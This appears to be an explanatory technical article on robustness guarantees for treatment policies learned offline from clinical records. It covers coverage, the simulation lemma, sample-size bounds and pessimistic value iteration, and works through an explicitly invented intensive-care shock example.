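# Robustness guarantees for treatment policies learned offline from clinical records

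## What is a policy learned from records, and what would a guarantee about it say?

Offline reinforcement learning methods use a fixed set of past records to learn a rule for sequential decisions, with no new trials during learning. In medicine, the records are the charts of patients whom clinicians have already treated. The rule, or policy, recommends a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. Statisticians call this a dynamic treatment regime, meaning a sequence of decision rules, one per stage of care, that fit the treatment to the patient's history so far. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 that used reinforcement learning for such regimes or for precision medicine, concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. The best-known application,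 the AI Clinician, learned from intensive-care records how to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in sepsis.

A learned policy is of interest only where it departs from what clinicians did, and the records contain few or no examples of those departures. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a good score on a historical dataset is not evidence that a policy will improve care. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, would keep a policy learned from hospital records out of use until someone can certify, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo. Guarantees are mathematical statements meant to provide that confidence, and they vary a good deal in what they guarantee.

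### States, actions and values

A state summarizes the patient's condition at the moment of a decision, using information such as blood pressure, blood tests, and hours since admission. An action is a treatment the clinician could choose at that moment. The patient then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, for instance 1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

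A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The behaviour policy is the rule by which clinicians made the recorded decisions. It mixes guidelines, habit and bedside judgement, and usually nobody wrote it down, so the analyst has to estimate it from the same records.

The policy value is the expected total reward if clinicians followed the policy. This total depends on the horizon, which is the number of decisions over which rewards count, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, explains that a discount factor near 1 favours long-term results such as survival, while a factor near 0 favours quick physiological improvement. Coverage is how well the records represent the states and actions that a policy would produce.

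In symbols, s is a state, a an action, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the patient moves to state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and β(a | s) is the same quantity for the behaviour policy. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and discount factor γ, the policy value is

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over all the courses that the illness could take under π. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. For γ below 1, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 decisions, and rewards several times further off hardly count.

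These pieces together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. The Markov assumption is that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Under that assumption, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out, the probability of a whole course of illness is the probability of the first state multiplied at every step by π(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a). Replacing one policy with another changes the π terms but not the P terms. An analyst can therefore learn about a policy that no clinician has followed by estimating P from records of ordinary practice and combining it with the new π.

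### What records leave out

How well that works depends on where the data come from. Chen and colleagues distinguish three sources. With a simulator, the analyst can try any action in any state, as often as needed. In online learning, the algorithm acts in the real environment and uses earlier trials to choose the next one. In offline learning, it has only a static dataset.

Learning in a simulator and learning by online experimentation are both mostly impractical for treating patients. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that an accurate simulator is hard to build because it would have to model human biology and psychology. Without one, an online algorithm would have to experiment on real patients, and it would tend to make its worst decisions early, when it has the least data.

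A record holds one treatment and one outcome for each decision. It does not show the counterfactual, which is the outcome the same patient would have had under another treatment. An analyst can only estimate that outcome from other patients who were in the same recorded state and received the other treatment. Such patients have to exist, and they have to be comparable in everything that affects the outcome.

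Clinical records often contain few examples of certain treatments in certain patient states. *POLAR* (2025), which proposes a method for learning treatment regimes from partly covered data, traces these gaps to physicians' preferences, institutional guidelines and limited resources. If a guideline rules out a drug in some state, the records will contain no use of the drug in that state, however many patients the hospital treats. In its simplest form, coverage requires that clinicians have some chance of choosing any action the learned policy might choose in the same state: β(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0. Zhao adds that a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least.

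### An invented example

In this invented example, an intensive-care unit has treated 139 patients in shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. A clinician reviewed each patient's treatment every four hours, making 920 decisions in all. In 900 of them the clinician gave the usual drug, A, and in the other 20 added drug B.

| Action | Decisions | Recovered within four hours | Died | Still in shock |
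|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug A | 900 | 90 (0.10) | 45 (0.05) | 765 (0.85) |
| Added drug B | 20 | 3 (0.15) | 1 (0.05) | 16 (0.80) |

There are three states: in shock, recovered and dead. The last two end the course, so only shock requires a decision. The reward is 1 on recovery and 0 otherwise. It is not discounted (γ = 1), because a recovery on the third day is worth as much as one on the first. The policy value is therefore the probability of recovery. The figures in brackets are the estimated transition probabilities, calculated as counts divided by decisions.

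Under the policy that always gives A, after four hours the patient has recovered with probability 0.10, or is still in shock with probability 0.85 and faces the same prospects as before. Hence V = 0.10 + 0.85V, which gives V = 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. For the policy that always adds B, the same reasoning gives V = 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Current care adds B at about one decision in 46, and its recovery rate is almost the same as that of always giving A, with 93 of the 139 patients recovering, or 0.67. This example has no fixed horizon, but the average length of a course serves the same purpose. It is 1/0.15, or 6.7 decisions, under A and 5 decisions under B.

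A naive learner treats these estimates as true and picks the larger, so it recommends B for everyone. The estimate for B comes from 20 decisions, but after 16 of them the patient stayed in shock, which affects the estimated length of illness and not the estimated chance of recovery. The other four led to three recoveries and one death, so the estimated chance of recovery is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The same calculation for the other treatment gives 90/(90 + 45) = 0.67. If one of the three patients who recovered under B had died instead, the estimate for B would be 0.50.

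Luck alone could easily have produced the result. If B were exactly as good as A, each course ending under B would end in recovery with probability 2/3. Three or more of four such courses would then end in recovery 59% of the time, and in those cases the naive learner would prefer B. Even if B's true value were only 0.50, the learner would prefer it 31% of the time.

More records do not solve this problem unless they cover the treatment that has few records. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the dataset contains the better of two options N − 1 times and the worse one once, with noisy results for both. Picking the option with the higher observed average then selects the worse one with probability of at least 7.5%, however large N is, because the worse option still has only one noisy observation.

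Coverage can now have a number. Let d(s, a) be the share of a policy's decisions that fall on action a in state s, and μ(s, a) the same share in the records. The concentrability coefficient, as Jiang and Xie define it for a fixed policy, is the largest ratio between the two:

C(π) = max d(s, a)/μ(s, a).

The coefficient C(π) equals 1 when the records match the policy perfectly. It is 920/900, or 1.02, for always-A and 920/20, or 46, for always-B. Jiang and Xie derive an error bound for one way of estimating a policy's value, and the bound grows with √(C(π)/n), where n is the number of recorded decisions. Dividing the 920 decisions by the coefficient gives the number that bear on the policy, which is 900 for A and 20 for B. If a policy uses an action in a state where the records never contain that action, the coefficient is infinite. Steier notes that when this happens for the policy one is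 trying to learn, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

### The parts of a guarantee

What could the analyst in this unit honestly promise? Any guarantee has to settle what it compares with what, over which set of possible worlds, with what probability and on which assumptions. If π̂ is the learned policy and V(π; P) is the value of a policy when the true transition probabilities are P, many guarantees have the form

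for every P in the set: Pr[V(π̂; P) ≥ benchmark − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The benchmark may be the best possible policy, current care or a fixed number, and ε is the shortfall that the guarantee allows. A guarantee with a large ε can be of little use. In the example, all values lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee of coming within 0.5 of the best policy would hold for many policies that no hospital would want.

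The guarantee covers a set of possible worlds because nobody knows P. A guarantee that held only for the estimated probabilities would have the same flaw as the naive learner. Some guarantees allow every conceivable P and rely on the records to rule out most of them in practice. Others cover only probabilities within a stated distance of the estimate.

The probability 1 − δ is taken over the draw of the records. Had a different 139 patients come through the unit, the counts would have been different and the same procedure might have produced a different policy. With δ = 0.05, at most one such draw in twenty leads to a policy that fails to meet the guarantee. The probability is not a patient's chance of recovery, or the chance that the particular policy already learned is a good one. Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where δ governs "probably" and ε governs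 "approximately".

When people quote a result, they are most likely to leave out its assumptions. For the shock unit, these would include the Markov property, which means that a patient in the tenth hour of shock has the same prospects as a new arrival. The transition probabilities would also have to be stable, the charts correct, and there could be no unrecorded factor that both made patients more likely to receive B and affected their recovery. Theoretical work often also assumes that the recorded transitions are independent draws. Chen and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the analysis often extends to data from one continuous course.

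Four kinds of guarantee recur in the literature:

- Near-optimality among covered policies: with high probability, the learned policy's value is at most ε below that of the best policy whose states and actions the records cover.
- Worst-case value: the policy achieves at least a stated value under every member of an uncertainty set, the collection of transition probabilities against which it offers protection.
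- Safe policy improvement: with high probability, the new policy is no worse than a baseline, usually current care, by more than a stated margin.
- An interval for a fixed policy: with high probability, a range computed from the records contains the true value of one policy chosen beforehand.

Establishing one of these guarantees for a policy can leave the others unsettled. A hospital deciding whether to change its practice mostly wants the comparison with current care. A near-optimal policy is at most ε worse than current care, since current care cannot beat the best policy, but ε may be larger than any available improvement. An interval does not select a policy, and a valid interval for always-B may still be too wide to show whether B is better than A.

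### Errors that more records cure, and errors that they do not

The simplest threat to any of these guarantees is sampling error, the difference between an estimated probability and the true one caused by having a finite sample. This is the error that δ describes. For the chance of recovery within four hours, the standard error is about 0.01 under A and 0.08 under B. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of relevant records, so a hundred times as many decisions with B would reduce it to 0.008 under B. At the unit's present rate of adding B, that would require 92,000 decisions and some 13,900 patients, so collecting enough records is slow when a treatment is rare.

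More data does not correct a wrong assumption. Suppose the clinicians added B mainly for patients who seemed to be improving, but did not record that impression. Those patients might have done just as well on A. Another 13,900 patients treated in the same way would again give B a value near 0.75, now with a narrow margin around the wrong number. Zhao therefore puts identification (whether the data can reveal the effect at all) before estimation (how precisely they do so). Methods that are cautious about rarely tried actions help with estimation, but they cannot, Zhao writes, "repair unidentified causal effects".

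Using a policy at a different hospital from the one that supplied the records has a similar effect. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes a hospital that wants to learn a treatment regime but has only another hospital's records. If the two hospitals have different transition probabilities, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the other hospital's probabilities but does not remove the error caused by the difference.

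An estimation method can depend on an assumption whose failure no amount of data can correct. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a fixed policy's value by repeated regression, with each round predicting the immediate reward plus the previous round's estimate for the next state. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that this procedure can diverge even with infinite data, exact regressions and a family of candidate functions that contains the right answer. This can happen because each round's target depends on the previous estimate, and the family must be able to represent all of these targets as well as the final answer. Enlarging the family does not reliably help, because each added function creates another target that the family must contain.

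An analyst can loosen some assumptions by accepting a lower guaranteed value. For example, instead of assuming that two hospitals have identical transition probabilities, the analyst can let them differ by up to a stated amount. The guaranteed value falls because the guarantee must then hold for every possibility in that range. Someone still has to choose the amount, which cannot be found in records from one hospital. Zhao asks that such ranges be based on observed or clinically plausible change, because a mathematical worst case gives false reassurance if it leaves out the change that actually occurs.

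## How does an error in the transition probabilities become an error in policy value?

As already noted, one death in place of a recovery under drug B would lower the estimated value of always adding B from 0.75 to 0.50. The estimated probability of recovery within four hours would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 and that of death would rise from 0.05 to 0.10, while the probability of staying in shock would remain 0.80. The value changes five times as much as either probability because a patient on B faces five decisions on average, and the error of 0.05 recurs at each one.

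The simulation lemma generalizes this arithmetic. It converts a limit on the error of single steps into a limit on the error of a policy's value. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma while studying how an algorithm should explore an unfamiliar environment. Theorists now also use it to work out how accurate a value computed from fixed records can be.

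### From one step to a whole course

The lemma compares the value of one policy in two processes, the true one and the one estimated from records. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). It assumes that, in every state, the estimated reward is within ε_R of the true reward and the estimated next-state probabilities are within ε_T of the true ones in L1 distance. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 2 when no state has positive probability under both. In the example with the extra death, it is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Kearns and Singh bounded the error of each probability separately. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the L1 version to later work and gives the usual proof.

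Let V(s) be the policy's true value starting from state s. Let R(s) and P(s′ | s) be the reward and the transition probabilities, averaged over the actions the policy may choose, and let a hat mark an estimate. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

The same equation holds for V̂ with the estimated quantities. Subtract one from the other. The rewards contribute at most ε_R to the difference. To split up the rest, add and subtract the average of the true values under the estimated probabilities, which gives

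γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the cost of getting the next state wrong once. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every V(s′) does not change the sum. If the constant is the midpoint of the possible values, 1/(2(1 − γ)), what remains of each value is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size, and the sum is at most ε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is an average of the value errors at the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest value error in any state. Call that largest error Δ. Then

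Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), multiplies a reward error once and a transition error twice. A transition error picks up one factor because it can recur at every decision, and the other because a patient whom the model sends to the wrong state can gain or lose the rewards of the whole remaining course. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that reward errors are the milder problem. They attribute some methods' practice of running a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time to the squared horizon. Another remedy is to fit a model that predicts several steps at once and so never works from its own predictions, although outcomes several steps ahead are harder to predict.

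### How errors compound

Suppose the rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.1, which means the model puts at most five percentage points of probability on the wrong next states. With γ = 0.95, the lemma's bound on the value error is 19, while the largest possible value is 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 495, while the largest possible value is 100.

The bound is 495 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100 because the proof counts some probability more than once. At every step it adds another five percentage points of misplaced probability, even though only probability that is still correctly placed can become misplaced. The total therefore reaches 100% after 20 steps and keeps growing.

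Lobel and Parr correct this by tracking the probability that the two processes share. The overlap of two probability distributions p and p̂ is Σ min(pᵢ, p̂ᵢ), which equals 1 minus half their L1 distance. Both processes start with the same patient in the same state, so their overlap starts at 1. At every step, the shared probability is spread over the states identically in both processes. From each state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2, so at least that fraction of the shared probability is still shared one step later. The overlap after t steps is therefore at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ.

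The shared part earns almost the same reward in both processes, with a difference of at most ε_R. In the worst case the rest earns 1 in one process and 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. Weighting these differences by γᵗ and adding them up gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | ε_T | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
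|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.1 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 495 | 83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33 |

The two bounds converge as the error shrinks, because the older one is the linear approximation to the newer one at zero error. The newer bound therefore improves most on the older one when the model is poor or the horizon is long, but in those cases even the newer bound is usually too large to be useful in practice.

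If the analyst knows only ε_R and ε_T, no smaller bound can hold. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state process. In the true process, neither state ever leads to the other, and the first gives a reward of 1 at every step while the second gives 0. In the estimated process, the first state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R and leads to the second with probability ε_T/2 at each step. The true value of the first state is 1/(1 − γ) and the estimated value is (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)), so the difference equals the bound. Discounting by γ can be read as a fixed chance that the process ends at each step, and the model error then acts as an additional chance of ending. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.1, this error shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 17.

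The same happens with a single reward for survival. Suppose the reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 20 steps, with no discounting. If no patient dies but the model assigns a 5% chance of death at each step, the true value is 1 and the estimated value is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The error is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, the largest error that ε_T = 0.1 permits. Adding up 0.05 for each of the 20 steps would give a looser bound of 1.

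These examples are extreme because every error in them changes the value in the same direction. In most models, some errors raise the value and others lower it, but an analyst who knows only ε_T cannot assume that they cancel.

### How many records a given accuracy takes

To use either bound the analyst has to get ε_T from the records. The usual tool is the Weissman inequality, which Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate and build on. For k possible next states and n recorded visits to a state-action pair, it implies

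Pr[L1 distance ≥ ε_T] ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) e^(−nε_T²/2).

The factor 2ᵏ appears because the L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states, and k states form 2ᵏ groups. The AI Clinician used 750 states and 25 actions, which make 18,750 state-action pairs. With 750 states, an ε_T of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 105,000 visits to each pair, or about two billion decisions in total, even if clinicians had spread them evenly across the pairs.

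A sharper inequality would not greatly reduce the number of visits required. Mardia and colleagues improve on the Weissman inequality mainly when the possible next states are about as numerous as the visits or more so, and with 105,000 visits and 750 states their bound is weaker than Weissman's. If all 750 next states were equally likely, the average L1 distance would still be 0.1 after about 48,000 visits, because 750 small errors add up. Knowing that most transitions cannot occur would help. If only 75 next states were possible from each state, and the analyst knew which, the number of visits required would fall to about 11,000.

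For the shock unit, which has three possible next states, the same inequality requires 958 visits. The 900 decisions with A are just short of that number, and ε_T is 0.10. With only 20 decisions for B, ε_T is 0.69, which is large enough to be consistent with no patient recovering on B.

### Errors that leave the value alone

An accurate value does not require a small L1 distance. Suppose that, of the 20 decisions with B, 6 had led to recovery, 2 to death and 12 to another four hours in shock. The L1 distance from the original estimates would be 0.40, four times the distance that the one extra death produced, but the value would still be 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

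An exact version of the simulation lemma, which Jamieson presents in lecture slides on the statistics of reinforcement learning, explains why. When the rewards are known, the error in a policy's value is

V − V̂ = Σ N̂(s, a) · γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

where the outer sum runs over states and actions, and N̂(s, a) is the expected number of times, discounted, that a patient under the policy comes to action a in state s in the estimated process. The inner sum is the error in the average value of the next state. It is the only way in which an error in the probabilities affects the result. For the 6, 2 and 12 patients, the true value is 1 for recovered, 0.75 for in shock and 0 for dead. Recovery gains 0.15 of probability and shock loses 0.20, so the inner sum is 0.15 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 0. For the extra death it is −0.05, and five visits multiply it to −0.25.

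The inner sum is an error in a single average, and estimating one average takes far fewer records than estimating 750 probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, as given in course notes from WPI (2025), states that the average of n independent observations, each within a range of width w, is within w√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. An L1 distance of 0.1 can shift the average value of the next state by at most 5% of the range of values. Using Hoeffding's inequality to limit that shift to 5% directly, at the same 95% confidence, takes 738 visits to each pair, however many states there are, compared with 105,000 using the Weissman inequality. For the limit to hold for all 18,750 pairs at once, each pair needs about 2,700 visits.

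Over an effective horizon of 20, a shift of 5% per step still adds up to the same useless bound of 19 out of 20. To reduce the bound to 2, the analyst would need about 67,000 visits to each state-action pair with this method, and about 7.6 million using the L1 distance and the Lobel and Parr bound.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires that the number of observations not depend on their outcomes. Clinical records can violate this condition, because a patient who stays in shock needs another decision, which adds an observation. The WPI notes deal with this by requiring the limit to hold for every number of observations that could have occurred, which raises the count by a logarithmic term.

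More seriously, the values V(s′) must not depend on the records. They meet this condition if the analyst fixed the policy beforehand, because the policy's true value is then a fixed quantity, even though nobody knows it. They fail it if the analyst chose the policy by looking at the same records. The simplest remedy is to go back to the L1 distance, which covers every possible V at once. The lecture slides *Sample Complexity* give the resulting total for coming within ε of the best policy when a simulator supplies equally many samples of every pair. Up to a constant, it is

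S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) · ln(SA/δ)

for S states and A actions. One factor of S is the price of estimating whole sets of probabilities. It is possible to avoid most of that price by working with the value function of the truly best policy, which the records cannot influence. Kalyanakrishnan and Shah improve the known counts for planning in an estimated model when the permitted chance of failure is small. For problems with a fixed number of steps, whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step, they also prove that no method can do substantially better in that regime.

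### Errors count where the policy leads

The other factor in the exact formula, N̂(s, a), is zero for any action that the policy never takes, so errors in B's probabilities do not affect the estimated value of always giving A. Current care adds B at 20 decisions for 139 patients, or 0.14 times per patient. An error of 0.05 in B's chance of recovery therefore changes the estimated value of current care by 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.007, or one patient in 139. The same error changes the estimated value of always adding B by 0.25, about 35 times as much.

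This makes it risky to judge a model by its average accuracy on the records. B accounts for one recorded decision in 46, so a model with an error of 0.05 under B and none under A has an average error of 0.0011 per decision, or about 0.1%, which would look excellent. For always-B, multiplying that average by the concentrability coefficient of 46 and the average course length of five decisions brings the error back to 0.25.

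Luo and colleagues make the related criticism that the original lemma needs the largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to assess in practice. They present a version that uses the average error over the recorded decisions and adds a second term for the distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies. For rewards of at most 1, the second term is 2√2 · √ε_π/(1 − γ)², where ε_π is the largest divergence in any state. At γ = 0.95, this term reaches 20, the maximum policy value, once ε_π passes 0.0003. Raising the share of decisions with drug B from 2.2% to 2.6% would be enough. The analyst can measure the error used in this version, but at long horizons the bound is uninformative for a policy that departs noticeably from current practice.

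### Choosing the best policy in an estimated model

When the policy is fixed, as it has been so far, its estimated value tends to be about right on average. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, checked this on the records of a mail-order firm that chose which customers would receive each catalogue. They sorted 1.72 million customers into 64 states by purchase history, split the 164 million observations into 250 equal samples, and estimated the value of the firm's past policy from each sample. The estimates averaged $28.65 per customer, compared with $28.54 from the full data.

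Individual samples were less reliable. The transition probabilities were off by only 0.0006 on average, yet the middle 95% of the value estimates ran from $26.59 to $30.49. In a second experiment with larger samples, the average bias rose with the discount factor, from 0.12% of the value at γ = 0.5 to 2.4% at γ = 0.996, but it was always smaller than the spread of the estimates.

Mannor and colleagues warn that their formulas for bias and spread do not apply to a policy chosen by optimizing in the estimated model. They illustrate the problem with two actions whose random rewards average zero. An analyst who tries each action n times and keeps the one with the higher observed average will, on average, report a positive value. The larger of the two unbiased estimates is biased upward because the analyst is more likely to keep an action when its observed average happens to be too high. If the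 rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and n is 20, the reported value averages 0.13 with two actions and 0.44 with 25.

The naive learner in the shock unit has the same problem. If B's true value is 0.67, no better than A's, the estimate for B is right on average, but it averages 0.83 in the cases where the learner recommends B by luck. A hospital that adopted the recommendation would see its recovery rate stay at 0.67. It might then blame how clinicians applied the policy, when the only error was selecting B because its estimate happened to be high.

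How much can this cost? Let π* be the best policy in the true process and π̂ the best in the estimated one. The loss from using π̂ is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimated value of all policies. The first and last brackets are each the error in evaluating a single policy. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest evaluation error. Lobel and Parr use this step to extend their bound from evaluation to planning, and Yang and colleagues use it for policies judged by their worst case. With ε_T = 0.1, the bound on the loss becomes 19.5 out of a maximum of 20 at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99 it becomes 166, which exceeds the maximum of 100.

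The loss reaches the full bound only if the model underestimates the best policy as much as it overestimates the chosen one. Suppose the chosen policy, B, has a true value of 0.50 and the estimates for A are exact. The first bracket is 0, the middle one is 0.67 − 0.75 = −0.08, and the last is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The loss is their sum, 0.17, while the bound is 0.50. This loss comes entirely from overestimating the chosen policy, which is why many offline methods penalize rarely tried actions.

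### Fitting the model to the policies that will use it

Another approach is to fit the model differently. The usual method chooses the transition probabilities that best predict the recorded next states, so it gives most weight to the most common situations. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead look for the model that minimizes the largest error in value across all the policies someone might run in it. They set this up as a game in which one player picks a policy that the model misjudges and the other adjusts the model. Errors in a detail that has no effect on rewards, such as static on a background television, do not increase the error in value, although they would greatly reduce the model's predictive accuracy.

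Searching through all policies for the one whose value the model gets most wrong takes a lot of computation. Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the size of the model's error there. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the true one. A policy that earns a high total reward in this problem visits many states where the model is wrong. They prove that no policy's value error exceeds a constant times the highest achievable total. They call this relation a duality, but it holds in only one direction, because a policy can encounter many errors that cancel out or hardly affect its value.

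In practice they alternate between finding such states, collecting new data there and refitting the model. They tested this on five simulated control tasks, starting from data that under-represented states with abrupt dynamics, such as a foot hitting the ground. In those states, the prediction error was lower than a conventionally fitted model's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive states fell from 0.178 to 0.081. However, the conventional model was fitted only to the initial biased data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of the extra data.

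Another experiment is fairer in this respect. Dann and colleagues allowed both methods a million steps in the real task, which was itself a physics simulation, and then trained a new policy entirely inside each learned model. The policies trained in their models came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the conventional models failed in three. The conventional method had collected its data by pursuing reward, so this result supports their choice of where to collect data as much as their way of fitting the model.

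The experiments depend on collecting more data. Dann and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold if the data do not cover the states a policy will reach, and they collect new data to fill those gaps. In the shock unit, that would mean adding B for more patients because its effects are uncertain. With a fixed set of records, an analyst can still weight errors by their effect on value, but the estimate for B will rest on the same 20 decisions.

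## What can be guaranteed when some treatments were rarely given?

The naive learner in the shock unit gives an estimate from 20 decisions the same weight as one from 900. A pessimistic learner instead scores each action by a lower confidence bound, which the true value exceeds with high probability. It then recommends a treatment with few records only if its estimated value is much higher than that of a common treatment.

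### A penalty at every step

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, build pessimism into value iteration, the standard procedure for finding the best policy in a known model. The analyst estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the records and counts how often each action occurs in each state. All values start at 0. The algorithm then rescores every action from the current values of the next states, a step known as a backup:

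Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Pessimistic value iteration differs from ordinary value iteration only in subtracting a penalty b(s, a) from each action's score. It sets V(s) to the largest score in state s and repeats the backup until the values settle. The learned policy then takes the highest-scoring action in each state. The penalty shrinks as the number of records n for that state and action grows. When values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality suggests b = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

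With δ = 0.05, the penalty in the shock unit is 0.045 for A and 0.304 for B. The first backup gives A a score of 0.10 − 0.045 = 0.055 and B a score of 0.15 − 0.304 = −0.154. Further backups raise the value of being in shock until it satisfies V = 0.10 − 0.045 + 0.85V, which gives 0.36. B then scores about 0.14, so the algorithm recommends A.

The lower bound of 0.36 is far below A's estimated value of 0.67 because the algorithm subtracts a penalty of 0.045 at every decision. A course under A lasts 6.7 decisions on average, so the penalties remove 0.045 × 6.7 ≈ 0.30 in total.

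Each of the two penalties is large enough with probability 95%, so both are large enough with probability at least 90%. To keep 95% overall, Rashidinejad and colleagues multiply the 2 inside the logarithm by the number of actions. This raises the penalties to 0.049 and 0.331 and lowers the bound for A to 0.34.

The recommendation is less sensitive to the size of the penalty than the bound is. The algorithm would still recommend A if the penalties were a tenth as large. But even if B really is better, the algorithm would switch to it only after about 29,600 patients, assuming the unit kept adding B at its present rate and the observed frequencies stayed the same.

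With an extremely large penalty, the method picks the most frequently used action. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this rule can beat pessimism for a single decision in a single state. If clinicians chose the best action more than half the time, the rule's expected loss falls exponentially with the number of records, whereas the bound for pessimism falls only as one over the square root of that number. The rule fails completely if the best action was in the minority. It can also fail when there are several states, because clinicians who usually choose well overall may still usually choose badly in some states.

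### Competing with any policy the records cover

In the earlier example, most of the loss from using a learned policy came from overestimating the policy that the learner chose. Pessimism removes that part of the loss. Let L(π) be the value of policy π with the penalties subtracted, and suppose each penalty is at least as large as the error in the average value of the next state that it is meant to cover. Then L(π̂) ≤ V(π̂), so the learned policy π̂ is at least as good as its score L(π̂).

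Now take any other policy π. The algorithm chose π̂ because it had the highest score, so L(π̂) ≥ L(π). The score L(π) can fall short of the true value V(π) for two reasons: the algorithm subtracted penalties, and the estimates may already have been too low by as much as the penalties. Putting these steps together gives

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ N(s, a) b(s, a),

where N(s, a) is again the expected number of discounted visits under π, this time in the true process. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a bound of this form for any penalty that covers the error.

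The sum contains only the penalties that π would incur, so the bound is unaffected by how poor the records are for treatments that π never uses. For always-A, the right-hand side is 2 × 6.7 × 0.045 = 0.60, if the estimated length of a course is correct. For always-B, it is 2 × 5 × 0.304 = 3.04, which guarantees nothing because the values cannot exceed 1.

The concentrability coefficient C(π), which compares a policy's decisions with those on record, expresses the same dependence as a single number. Earlier theory typically required a limit on the largest coefficient of any policy, which is 46 for this unit whichever drug is better. Pessimism requires a limit only on the single-policy coefficient C*, the coefficient of the best policy, which is 1.02 if A is better and 46 if B is better.

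The theorem's guarantee is therefore strongest where clinicians already make mostly good choices, and weakest where a rarely used drug would have been better. The algorithm does not need C* as an input, and the analyst cannot calculate it without knowing the best policy.

### How many records does it take?

Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the expected loss of their algorithm by a multiple of √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)), where S is the number of states and N the number of recorded decisions. To come within ε of the best policy, the number of records must therefore be of the order of

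SC*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²).

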